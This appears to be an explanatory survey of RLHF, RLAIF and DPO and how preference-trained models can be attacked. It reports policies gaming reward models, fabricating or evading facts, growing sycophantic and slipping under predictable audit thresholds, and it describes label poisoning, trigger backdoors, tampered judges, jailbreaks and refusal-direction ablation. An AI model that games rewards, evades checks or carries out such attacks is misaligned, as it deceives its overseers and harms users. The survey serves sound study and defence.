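# RLHF, RLAIF and DPO compared, and what each means for attacks on aligned models

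## What preference training is and who might attack it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are methods for training a language model on comparisons between answers. A person or a second language model marks one of two answers to the same prompt as better, and training then makes answers like it more likely. Developers use these methods to turn raw text predictors into assistants that are pleasant to use and that refuse certain requests, such as those for help building weapons. Someone who wants an assistant to misbehave can therefore either corrupt this training or get around its effects afterwards.

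### From text predictor to assistant

During pretraining, a developer trains a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model has absorbed a lot of information but is bad at conversation. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about governors, executive orders and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by further training that model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

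The first step from one to the other is supervised fine-tuning. People or stronger models write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to predict those answers. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, writes the loss for one example as a sum over its tokens:

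loss = −Σ log π(token | all the tokens before it)

Here π is the probability that the model gives to each token, so the loss falls as the example answer becomes more probable. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, since the model only needs to learn to write answers. They can also train the model to refuse at this stage by including refusals as example answers to harmful requests.

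Training a model to imitate example answers has two limits. People take much longer to write a good answer than to pick the better of two, and an example answer doesn't show the model what to avoid. Preference training addresses both problems with preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better (the chosen answer) and one as worse (the rejected answer).

The balance of data between the two stages has shifted towards fine-tuning. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern in 2022, used roughly 10,000 fine-tuning examples and then comparisons on 33,000 prompts. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the recipe of the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 models, used 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and then 150,000 preference pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025) adds a further stage of reinforcement learning after the preference pairs, so preference training is no longer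 the last stage that shapes how such a model behaves.

### Scores, policies and distance

Researchers call the model under training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. For a language model, each action is choosing the next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, so the policy defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

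To learn from pairs, a developer needs some link between "people preferred A" and a number that training can raise. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose two answers about descaling a kettle have scores of 2 and 1. Their difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so raters should prefer the first answer about 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, and a difference of 4 would give about 98%.

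Under this model, 27% of honest raters pick the lower-scoring kettle answer, so a single dishonest label looks just like an honest minority vote.

Training on preferences also needs a brake, because a policy that chases a score too hard can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, the reference model, and charges the policy for moving away from it. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

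KL(policy, reference) = average of [log π(answer) − log π_ref(answer)], over answers drawn from the policy

The divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. If the reference model splits evenly between two answers and the policy moves to 80–20, the divergence is about 0.19. If the policy instead gives 80% to an answer that the reference model produced once in ten thousand tries, the divergence is about 6.9. Promoting an answer that the reference model almost never gave therefore adds a much larger penalty than moving probability between familiar answers. A coefficient written β sets the strength of the penalty, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started.

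### Two choices, four combinations

A developer must choose who judges which answer is better and how to use those judgments in training. The judgments can come from people or from an AI judge, which is a language model that compares or scores answers. The developer can then use them to train a reward model, which scores any answer and supplies the target for reinforcement learning, or can adjust the policy on the compared pairs themselves with a direct loss, as in DPO.

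Human and AI feedback have each been used with both reinforcement learning and DPO. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training reward models on "love" reactions from users of Meta's chatbot and on expert annotators' choices, then using reinforcement learning. *ComPO* (2024) applies DPO to preferences taken from Reddit users' votes on one another's comments. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), AI judges score the policy's answers to about 117,000 instructions as it produces them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO trains the policy to score higher. Olmo 3 combines AI feedback with DPO. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a GPT model judged 125,000 of the pairs in its DPO stage.

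| | Reward model (or judge's score) with reinforcement learning | Direct loss on the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **People label** | RLHF, as in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* | DPO on human preferences, as in *ComPO* |
| **An AI judge labels** | RLAIF, as in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* | DPO on AI preferences, as in *Olmo 3* |

RLHF and RLAIF each specify both who or what provides the labels and how the labels are used, while DPO specifies only how they are used, so the three are not alternatives of the same kind. Lambert points out that people often say "RLHF" for the whole family of methods, which blurs the distinction further.

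Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but have a lot of bias. A large dataset partly averages out random errors but not a shared bias.

In *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but they are uncertain whether DPO or reinforcement learning produces the safer model.

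Olmo 3 also shows that the origin of the labels can matter a lot even when the loss stays fixed. For another 125,000 of its pairs, the developers took the chosen answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, without comparing the answers, because they assumed that the larger model writes better. The 7-billion-parameter version agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after the DPO stage, and the increase persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less sycophancy than training on the large-model, small-model pairs alone. The increase was a side effect of how the developers built the pairs, with no attacker involved.

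### Where an attacker can act

An attacker can target the labels, the judge, the prompt given to the finished model, or the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Access is the most useful of these for comparing training methods because it determines who could carry out the attack.

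Tampering with labels is a form of data poisoning, which means corrupting training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. It can require little access. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is an ordinary user who chooses prompts and votes the model's own answers up or down. By voting for answers that treat an invented animal, the "wag", as real, this user can get a model trained on those votes to make the same claim in quite different contexts. The effect appeared with both DPO and KTO, a related method that learns from single up or down votes.

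To measure the attack's maximum effect, the researchers also tested a stronger attacker who could place poisoned examples directly in the training set. These made up a tenth of its 2,000 examples. The 7-billion-parameter model then chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and 93% of open questions. Its score on a general knowledge test only fell from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a routine benchmark would not have revealed the damage. A tenth of the labels is a large share for an attacker to control at a commercial service with millions of users. But there is less feedback than traffic. In Meta's data, only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a love reaction, so the few people who do react have a lot of influence.

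A backdoor is harder to spot than poisoning that any user can see, because the poisoned behaviour appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. For example, a backdoored coding assistant might write sound code for everyone except users who mention a particular project. A developer who does not know the trigger can test the model at length and see nothing wrong.

To attack the judge, someone needs either control over the judge model and its instructions or enough knowledge of its biases to write answers it will overrate. Suppose a developer downloads a free judge that its uploader trained to favour answers recommending one brand of vitamin pill. The labels will lean towards that brand even if the developer's prompts and answers are clean. Vassilev and colleagues list this kind of model poisoning among supply-chain attacks. A tampered judge can do more damage than a dishonest annotator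 because it can corrupt every label it gives, not just one annotator's share.

Anyone who can type into the finished model can attempt a jailbreak, an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, such as a harmful request disguised as a student's innocent question. Peláez-González and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers, who have only the ordinary interface, from white-box attackers, who have the model's weights and can use them to work out which inputs to try. A jailbreak doesn't change the model, so the attacker has to repeat it in each new conversation.

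An attacker can download an open-weight model and change its weights directly. Changing a closed model requires stealing the weights or using a hosted service that lets customers continue the training. Someone might train an open model further on answers that comply with harmful requests, then distribute a copy that no longer refuses. Researchers often use a shortcut called refusal-direction ablation, which suppresses an internal signal associated with refusing. With either method, the attacker no longer needs a specially written prompt to get harmful answers.

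### Why success rates rarely compare

The standard measure for all of these attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that this rate often cannot support comparisons between models or methods, even though people quote it as a property of a model or method. They liken many such comparisons to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one.

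The number of tries accounts for much of the reported success of jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a jailbreak paper that credited its own method with 89% against Llama 2 13B Chat and a rival method with 31%. The rival method got one answer per request, while the new one got 392 and succeeded if the most promising answer passed. With a 1% chance of success per try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study and, without changing the wording, drew fifty answers to each from Llama 2 7B Chat at a highly random setting. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. The original study had reported 31% for the same model with one answer per request, though with a somewhat different judge.

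Some of those requests were hardly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering only one of the ten requests on political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in that category and presented them as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards.

Then somebody, or more often some program, has to decide what counts as success. If the true rate is α, the expected measured rate is

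(true positive rate) × α + (false positive rate) × (1 − α)

and both error rates can differ from one model to the next. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case with two models that both fail half the time, and a judge that is right about each of them 80% of the time. The measured rates come out at 46% and 60%.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, show the same problem with real outputs. Of the 76 papers they reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. They then ran eight common evaluators on the same set of answers from two Llama models under a single prompt attack, and the measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One evaluator scored Llama 3 as more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 2, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Another scored Llama 2 as more vulnerable because it missed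 many of Llama 3's fake news stories and fake reviews, although that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. A human annotator found similar success rates for the two models, 4.2% and 5.0%.

Small samples add statistical error. For example, five successes in a hundred attempts are compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 11%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses this problem for rare failures.

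Comparisons within one study that use the same evaluator and the same number of tries are much more reliable, especially when the gap is large. Wan and colleagues also applied refusal-direction ablation to the same two Llama models. All eight evaluators scored it between 58 and 91 percentage points higher than the prompt attack.

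## How RLHF trains a reward model and optimises against it

In RLHF, a supervised fine-tuned model first writes two or more answers to each prompt in a large set. People, or an AI judge in RLAIF, compare the answers. The developer fits a reward model to these comparisons, then trains the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Christiano and colleagues introduced the approach in 2017, and Ouyang and colleagues later used it to build InstructGPT. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes the standard pipeline similarly.

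### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. Instead of a probability for each possible next token, it outputs one number for the whole answer. Training applies the Bradley–Terry model to each preference pair:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1. A pair changes the model more when the model currently assigns a higher probability to the opposite ordering, so a false label on an easy pair has an especially large effect.

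Reward models trained this way still misrank many pairs. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from three small open model families on the same 20,000 pairs. On pairs held back from training, the Qwen version ranked 87% correctly, the Llama version 80% and the OLMo version 79%. Disagreement between human annotators can't explain the errors, because the labels came from two larger reward models.

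### The objective and its optimum

The policy should score well without moving too far from the reference model, so the developer maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. For a single prompt this is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. To find the best policy, multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

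π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this back into the objective leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

The term β log Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a harmful request: a good refusal, a clumsier refusal and a harmful answer.

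| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred refusal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.806 | 0.924 |
| Second refusal | 0.3 | 0 | 0.178 | 0.075 |
| Harmful answer | 0.2 | −2 | 0.016 | 0.001 |

At β = 1 the three multipliers are e¹ ≈ 2.718, e⁰ = 1 and e⁻² ≈ 0.135. The products are 1.359, 0.3 and 0.027, and dividing each by their sum of 1.686 gives the probabilities in the table. A policy that always gave the preferred refusal would get a reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.69, for a net of 0.31, compared with 0.52 for the optimal policy.

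All of this assumes that the rewards are correct. If the reward model mistakenly gives the harmful answer 2 instead of −2, the same formula raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.47 at β = 1 and to 0.73 at β = 0.5. A smaller β increases the effect of incorrect rewards as well as correct ones.

### One update of PPO and one of GRPO

Nobody can compute Z for a real model, because there are too many possible answers. Instead, developers sample answers, score them and adjust the policy a little at a time. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the usual algorithm for this in early RLHF.

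In one PPO update, the current policy writes answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and the KL penalty comes off the score. A separate network called the critic predicts, at each token, how much reward the answer will end up with. The difference between what happened and what the critic predicted is the advantage, A, which is positive for tokens that led to a better result than expected. PPO then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones, by maximising the average of

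min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

Here ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy generated the answer, and the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, if a token has a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.10, raising its probability above 0.12 does not increase the objective further. Clipping limits how far the policy moves in one update, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the reference model over all of training.

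The reward model gives only one score per answer, so PPO has to estimate how much each of several hundred tokens contributed to it. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the instability of RLHF on long answers to this problem. It divides the score among sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence, arguing that raters judge claims and sentences rather than single words.

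Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic, which saves a lot of memory. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares them with one another:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, and the update uses the same clipping as PPO. If four answers score 1, 1, 1 and 0, each answer that scored 1 gets an advantage of 0.58 and the one that scored 0 gets −1.73.

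Dividing by the standard deviation changes what the policy learns. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that in a group of two, the better answer always gets 1 and the worse one −1. A reward gap of 0.01, which may be noise in the reward model, therefore counts for as much as a gap of 10. Vojnovic and Yun also show that GRPO's usual penalty for leaving the reference model acts like a KL divergence with the two models swapped. GRPO therefore settles on a different policy from π*, although it would reach π* with an ordinary KL penalty and no division by the standard deviation. Some developers omit the penalty. He, Sun and colleagues (2026) do so when training models on mathematics, and call it standard practice in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*.

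Training runs also stop well short of the optimum. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took partly trained policies, edited the reward model to score headings and lists more highly, and continued training at three values of β with RLOO, another algorithm that compares answers to the same prompt. To a first approximation, the formula for π* implies that formatting should change four times as much at β = 0.0025 as at β = 0.01, but it changed just under twice as much. Over the first 30 steps, β made almost no difference. In a short run, the learning rate and the number of steps may therefore matter more than β. The experiments used one model with 1.7 billion parameters, so the exact figures may differ for larger models.

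### When the reward model is wrong

Reward overoptimisation occurs when training keeps raising the reward model's score after the answers have stopped getting better. Checking this with human raters throughout training would be expensive, so in 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of the raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, optimised policies against the smaller models, and scored those policies with both. The smaller model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem but did not remove it, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023).

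How far a policy can safely move depends on how many comparisons the reward model has learned from. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence from the reference model. Because of the logarithm, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. The researchers varied M from 600 to 300,000, and a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. It still explained about 95% after they added random noise that changed a third of the labels, though an attacker would choose which labels to change. They also simulated the optimisation by selecting or reweighting sampled answers, so the law still needs a test with trained policies.

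To study how policies get higher scores, Wang, Du and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama policies against Qwen and Llama reward models, with two larger reward models as the gold standard. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in training score had no matching gain in gold score. In one run, that share rose from 7% after 50 steps to 39% after 600.

They then asked the policies ordinary factual questions, along with questions about some 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that don't exist.

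| | Qwen policy: no answer to factual questions | Qwen policy: invented details | Llama policy: no answer to factual questions | Llama policy: invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 10% | 83% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen reward model | 10% | 97% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama reward model | 67% | 17% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident specifics, and the Llama one to a show of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. Neither checked facts. Both had learned from the same pool of comparisons, and each ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly, so a developer comparing them on accuracy alone could not have known that one would lead to fabrication and the other to evasion.

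The flaw can be simple. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. That would be a problem in safety training, since refusals often contain apologies too.

Part of the problem is that the reward model is trained on answers from the fine-tuned model but then has to score answers from a policy that has since changed. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that the standard estimate of the reward model is inconsistent after the first policy update, so even unlimited data might not produce the best policy. It proposes retraining the reward model during the run, without new labels, by giving more weight to existing comparisons that resemble the current policy's answers.

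A stronger KL penalty reduces the fall in gold score. In Wang, Du and colleagues' runs with β = 0.001, the score fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 when β was 0.01 or 0.05. But at their standard setting of 0.005, the policies still gained a lot of reward without a matching gain in gold score.

They also tried audits, which replaced the ordinary score with the gold score for a random share of training answers and added a fine if the ordinary score had been much too high. Frequent small fines worked better than rare large ones. With the expected fine held constant, auditing 20% of answers instead of 2% raised the policy's win rate by about 4 percentage points. When a fixed rule selected suspicious answers for audit instead, slightly more answers than expected landed just under the threshold, an early sign that policies can learn to evade a predictable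 check. A real developer would also need a substitute for the gold model, presumably careful human review or a much stronger judge.

A developer who repairs a reward model can get some idea of the effect before training the policy on it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues sampled answers from the current policy, scored them with the old and new reward models, and measured whether features such as length correlated with a rise in score. This forecast got the direction right for all 20 changes where it gave a consistent sign, and it explained 82% of the movement in formatting and length after 200 steps. Changes in answer quality were harder to forecast. The predicted ranking of their artificial edits by gold score held up well over the first 30 steps, but by step 200 the ranking by unearned reward had reversed. The predicted order of three realistic replacements for the whole reward model held throughout.

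### Repeated rounds

Another remedy is to collect fresh comparisons on the new policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a small policy, using a gold reward model instead of people to judge the answers. In the first round, policies that moved very far from the reference model got negative gold scores. After four rounds, policies at the same distance still scored above zero, though most of the improvement came in the first three.

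The best results came from training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarting the policy from the fine-tuned model each round. Policies that carried on from the previous round did much worse. Once such a policy had overoptimised badly, it did not recover in later rounds, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

Gauthier and colleagues argue that repeated training can go wrong because the policy produces the data for the next reward model. A policy that has settled on overrated answers therefore narrows what that reward model can learn. They call it alignment collapse when retraining reinforces the errors that the policy exploits. In a small simulation where they knew the true value of every action, standard training first approached the best policy and then drifted away from it. Collapse was particularly likely when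 the reward model was too small to represent people's real preferences. Wolf and colleagues' more encouraging results fit this explanation, since restarting the policy and keeping the old comparisons both weaken the feedback loop.

Their fix adjusts each answer's score by an estimate of how retraining the reward model on that answer would change it. An answer whose score would probably drop was overrated, so it loses points. They tested this on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, replacing PPO with a simpler procedure that picks the best of eight answers and trains the model to imitate it. A language model then compared the results on 817 questions. The version that could consult the true preferences beat standard training by 440 to 256, or 63% excluding ties. The version a developer could use won by 242 to 201, or 55% excluding 374 ties. The experiment doesn't show whether this small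 advantage would grow or vanish at a larger scale.

### When every answer in a group scores alike

GRPO has another weakness that even a perfect reward model wouldn't fix. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing about which answers are better. He et al. found that this happened in 28% to 45% of training batches on mathematics problems, where an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong.

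Safety training with a simple safe-or-unsafe reward has the same problem. If the policy gives a safe answer with probability p, a group of G answers contains both kinds with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight answers and p = 0.5, more than 99% of groups are mixed. With p = 0.01 only about 8% are, so the model learns least from the requests it handles worst. This also applies to harmless requests. If a model always refuses a question about killing a computer process, GRPO has no better answer to compare the refusals with.

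*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the groups of eight answers contained only unsafe ones. Developers often add a bonus for varied answers to keep the policy exploring. When all the answers the policy can reach are unsafe, the bonus just spreads probability over more kinds of unsafe answer. In the paper's experiments, this variety increased during training.

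The fix proposed by He and colleagues adds a few made-up rewards when calculating the group's mean and standard deviation. If every answer in a group is wrong, they all then score below the average, and GRPO makes them all less likely. This cut the share of wasted batches to between 11% and 18% and raised accuracy in mathematics by 4 to 6 percentage points. But making eight unsafe answers less likely doesn't show the model what a safe one looks like. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried three other general remedies for vanishing advantages on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and none beat plain GRPO on safety.

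The paper's own method also trains the model on a safe example answer to each harmful prompt, drops the least informative comparisons, and uses separate rewards for harmless prompts to discourage needless refusals. The average error rate over three tests of harmful answers and one of needless refusals was 19.6% before safety training, 17.9% after DPO, 15.5% after GRPO, 12.5% after supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO, and 1.9% with the full method. Without the safe examples, the method's error rate rose to 4.7%, so they account for only part of the improvement.

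Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, ran into the same problem when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to resist disguised harmful requests. The model refused nearly all the plain requests and answered all the disguised ones, so most groups offered little contrast. GRPO still raised refusals of the disguised requests from 0% to 48%. The researchers then sampled many answers from this half-trained model, kept the best refusals, and used another model to write refusals where it had produced none. They fine-tuned on these refusals and an equal number of helpful answers to harmless prompts. The usefulness of the model's harmful answers, scored and averaged over five kinds of attack it hadn't trained on, fell by 43%. The model refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but its score on a general test of conversation fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

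## How DPO trains directly on pairs of answers

DPO trains the policy on preference pairs with a single loss, roughly as supervised fine-tuning trains it on example answers, and needs no reward model or reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives this loss from the RLHF objective. In the paper's experiments, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising text and answering single questions.

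### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the previous section's formula for the reward in terms of the optimal RLHF policy, π*:

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so they share the same Z. Subtracting one reward from the other removes this incomputable term:

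r(chosen) − r(rejected) = β log(π*(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π*(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))

Applying σ to the right-hand side gives the probability that a rater prefers the chosen answer, and this expression contains only the two language models. The optimal policy is still unknown, so Rafailov and colleagues put the policy under training, π, in its place and adjust it until the observed labels are as probable as possible. For one pair, this means minimising

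loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)))

This is the reward model's loss from the previous section with β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) in place of the score. That quantity, the implicit reward, is positive for answers that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely.

For the three answers to a harmful request in the previous section, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives implicit rewards of about 0.48, −0.52 and −2.52. These are lower than the true rewards of 1, 0 and −2 by the same amount, log Z ≈ 0.52, so the differences between answers are exactly right. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, some policy's implicit reward can reproduce any set of Bradley–Terry preferences, and that adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

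In the original method, the reference model generates two answers to each prompt, people label which they prefer, and the developer trains the policy by minimising the loss on this fixed dataset. The policy generates no answers during training. Developers often save money by reusing public datasets whose answers came from another model. If that model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning the developer's own model on the chosen answers, so that the reference model is closer to the one that produced them.

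### What one update does

Training moves the model's weights a small step against the gradient of the loss. For one pair the gradient is

−β w [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)], where w = σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen)

Here ∇log π(y) is the direction of change in the model's weights that raises an answer's log probability fastest. Each update therefore pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, by an amount that depends on w. If the chosen answer's implicit reward leads by 2, w is 0.12. If it trails by 2, w is 0.88, so the wrongly ranked pair counts about seven times as much. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate when they left w out.

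As in reward model training, mislabeled easy pairs gain weight as DPO training proceeds. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, because all implicit rewards are zero before the first update.

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) point out in *Suan* that the weight also doesn't depend on how likely the answers are, so DPO gives the same weight to a pair the model would hardly ever write as to a pair it writes all the time.

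### IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO

Several well-known variants change one part of DPO. IPO, for example, uses a squared loss with a fixed target for the gap between the two answers' log ratios. DPO's loss keeps falling as that gap grows, which encourages overfitting when each pair has only one label. IPO's loss rises again if the gap exceeds the target.

KTO scores each answer separately and so needs no pairs.

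SimPO drops the reference model. It compares the two answers by their average log probability per token, so that length matters less, and requires the chosen answer to lead by a set margin. ORPO also drops the reference model, and combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning by adding to the fine-tuning loss a term that compares the odds of the two answers.

### The loss fixes only the gap

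DPO's loss depends on the chosen and rejected answers only through the gap between their implicit rewards. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes this as one equation with two unknowns and shows that the probabilities of both answers can rise, or both can fall towards zero, without changing the loss.

Suppose the training data for the harmful request contains a single pair, with the preferred refusal chosen and the clumsier one rejected. Here are four policies at β = 1, with their DPO loss on that pair and their RLHF objective, where higher is better.

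| Policy | Preferred refusal | Second refusal | Harmful answer | DPO loss | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| RLHF optimum | 0.806 | 0.178 | 0.016 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Same gap, mostly harmful | 0.271 | 0.060 | 0.669 | 0.31 | −1.61 |
| Wider gap, mostly harmful | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.15 | −1.63 |

In the last row, the probability of the chosen refusal has dropped from 0.5 to 0.3, so its implicit reward is log 0.6, or −0.51. The probability of the rejected refusal has dropped from 0.3 to 0.03, so its implicit reward is −2.30. The gap is 1.79 and the loss improves from 0.69 to 0.15, even though the model now gives the harmful answer two times in three. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answer's probability during such training.

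More labels on the same two refusals wouldn't help, because the second and third rows already have the best possible gap, which is 1 if 73% of raters prefer the first refusal, as the rewards imply. A pair with the preferred refusal chosen and the harmful answer rejected would expose the problem. The last policy's loss on that pair would be 1.88, far worse than the 0.69 before training. The problem would show up in RLHF without such a pair, provided the reward model scores the harmful answer correctly, because the policy would keep producing that answer during training.

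*Rethinking DPO* (2025) explains that the loss also rewards lowering the probability of the rejected answer more than raising that of the chosen one. This is because the logarithm is steep near zero. Raising the probability of the preferred refusal from 0.5 to 1 would add only 0.69 to the gap between the two log-probabilities, while each tenfold cut in the rejected answer's probability adds 2.30, with no limit on the total.

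The example shows what the loss permits, but training may not produce that result. If a model stored a separate score for each answer, one DPO update would raise the chosen refusal's score, lower the rejected refusal's and leave the harmful answer's unchanged. The chosen refusal would then become more likely. In a real language model, all the answers depend on the same weights, so changing one answer's score also changes the others.

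### Models that refused less after training to refuse

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) first looked for displacement in a very simple setting. Each prompt gave a statement for the model to agree or disagree with in a single token. They fine-tuned three models on the chosen token, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The chosen token's probability fell at some point in every run, by between 0.21 and 0.96. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely.

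This can happen because of how a model picks tokens. It compares an internal vector, the hidden embedding, with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. DPO moves the hidden embedding roughly in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. The vectors for "No" and "Never" are similar, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of what they share, including some of what makes both negative. The remainder can point towards "Yes".

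For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure that predicts which pairs cause the trouble, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H(chosen) · H(rejected) − H(chosen) · H(chosen)

H is the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over all the tokens of an answer, and the dot is the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. The researchers sorted two public preference datasets by this score and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the higher the subset's score, the more probability the chosen answers lost, without exception, while the lowest-scoring subsets made them more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, a measure that earlier work had suggested,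 predicted almost none of this change.

The next experiment tested whether DPO could make two already fairly safe models safer. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two answers to every harmful request in a set drawn from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals. A judge model identified which answers were refusals, and these were preferred over answers that complied. If both answers refused or neither did, a reward model picked the better one. DPO then trained each model on 85% of its own pairs.

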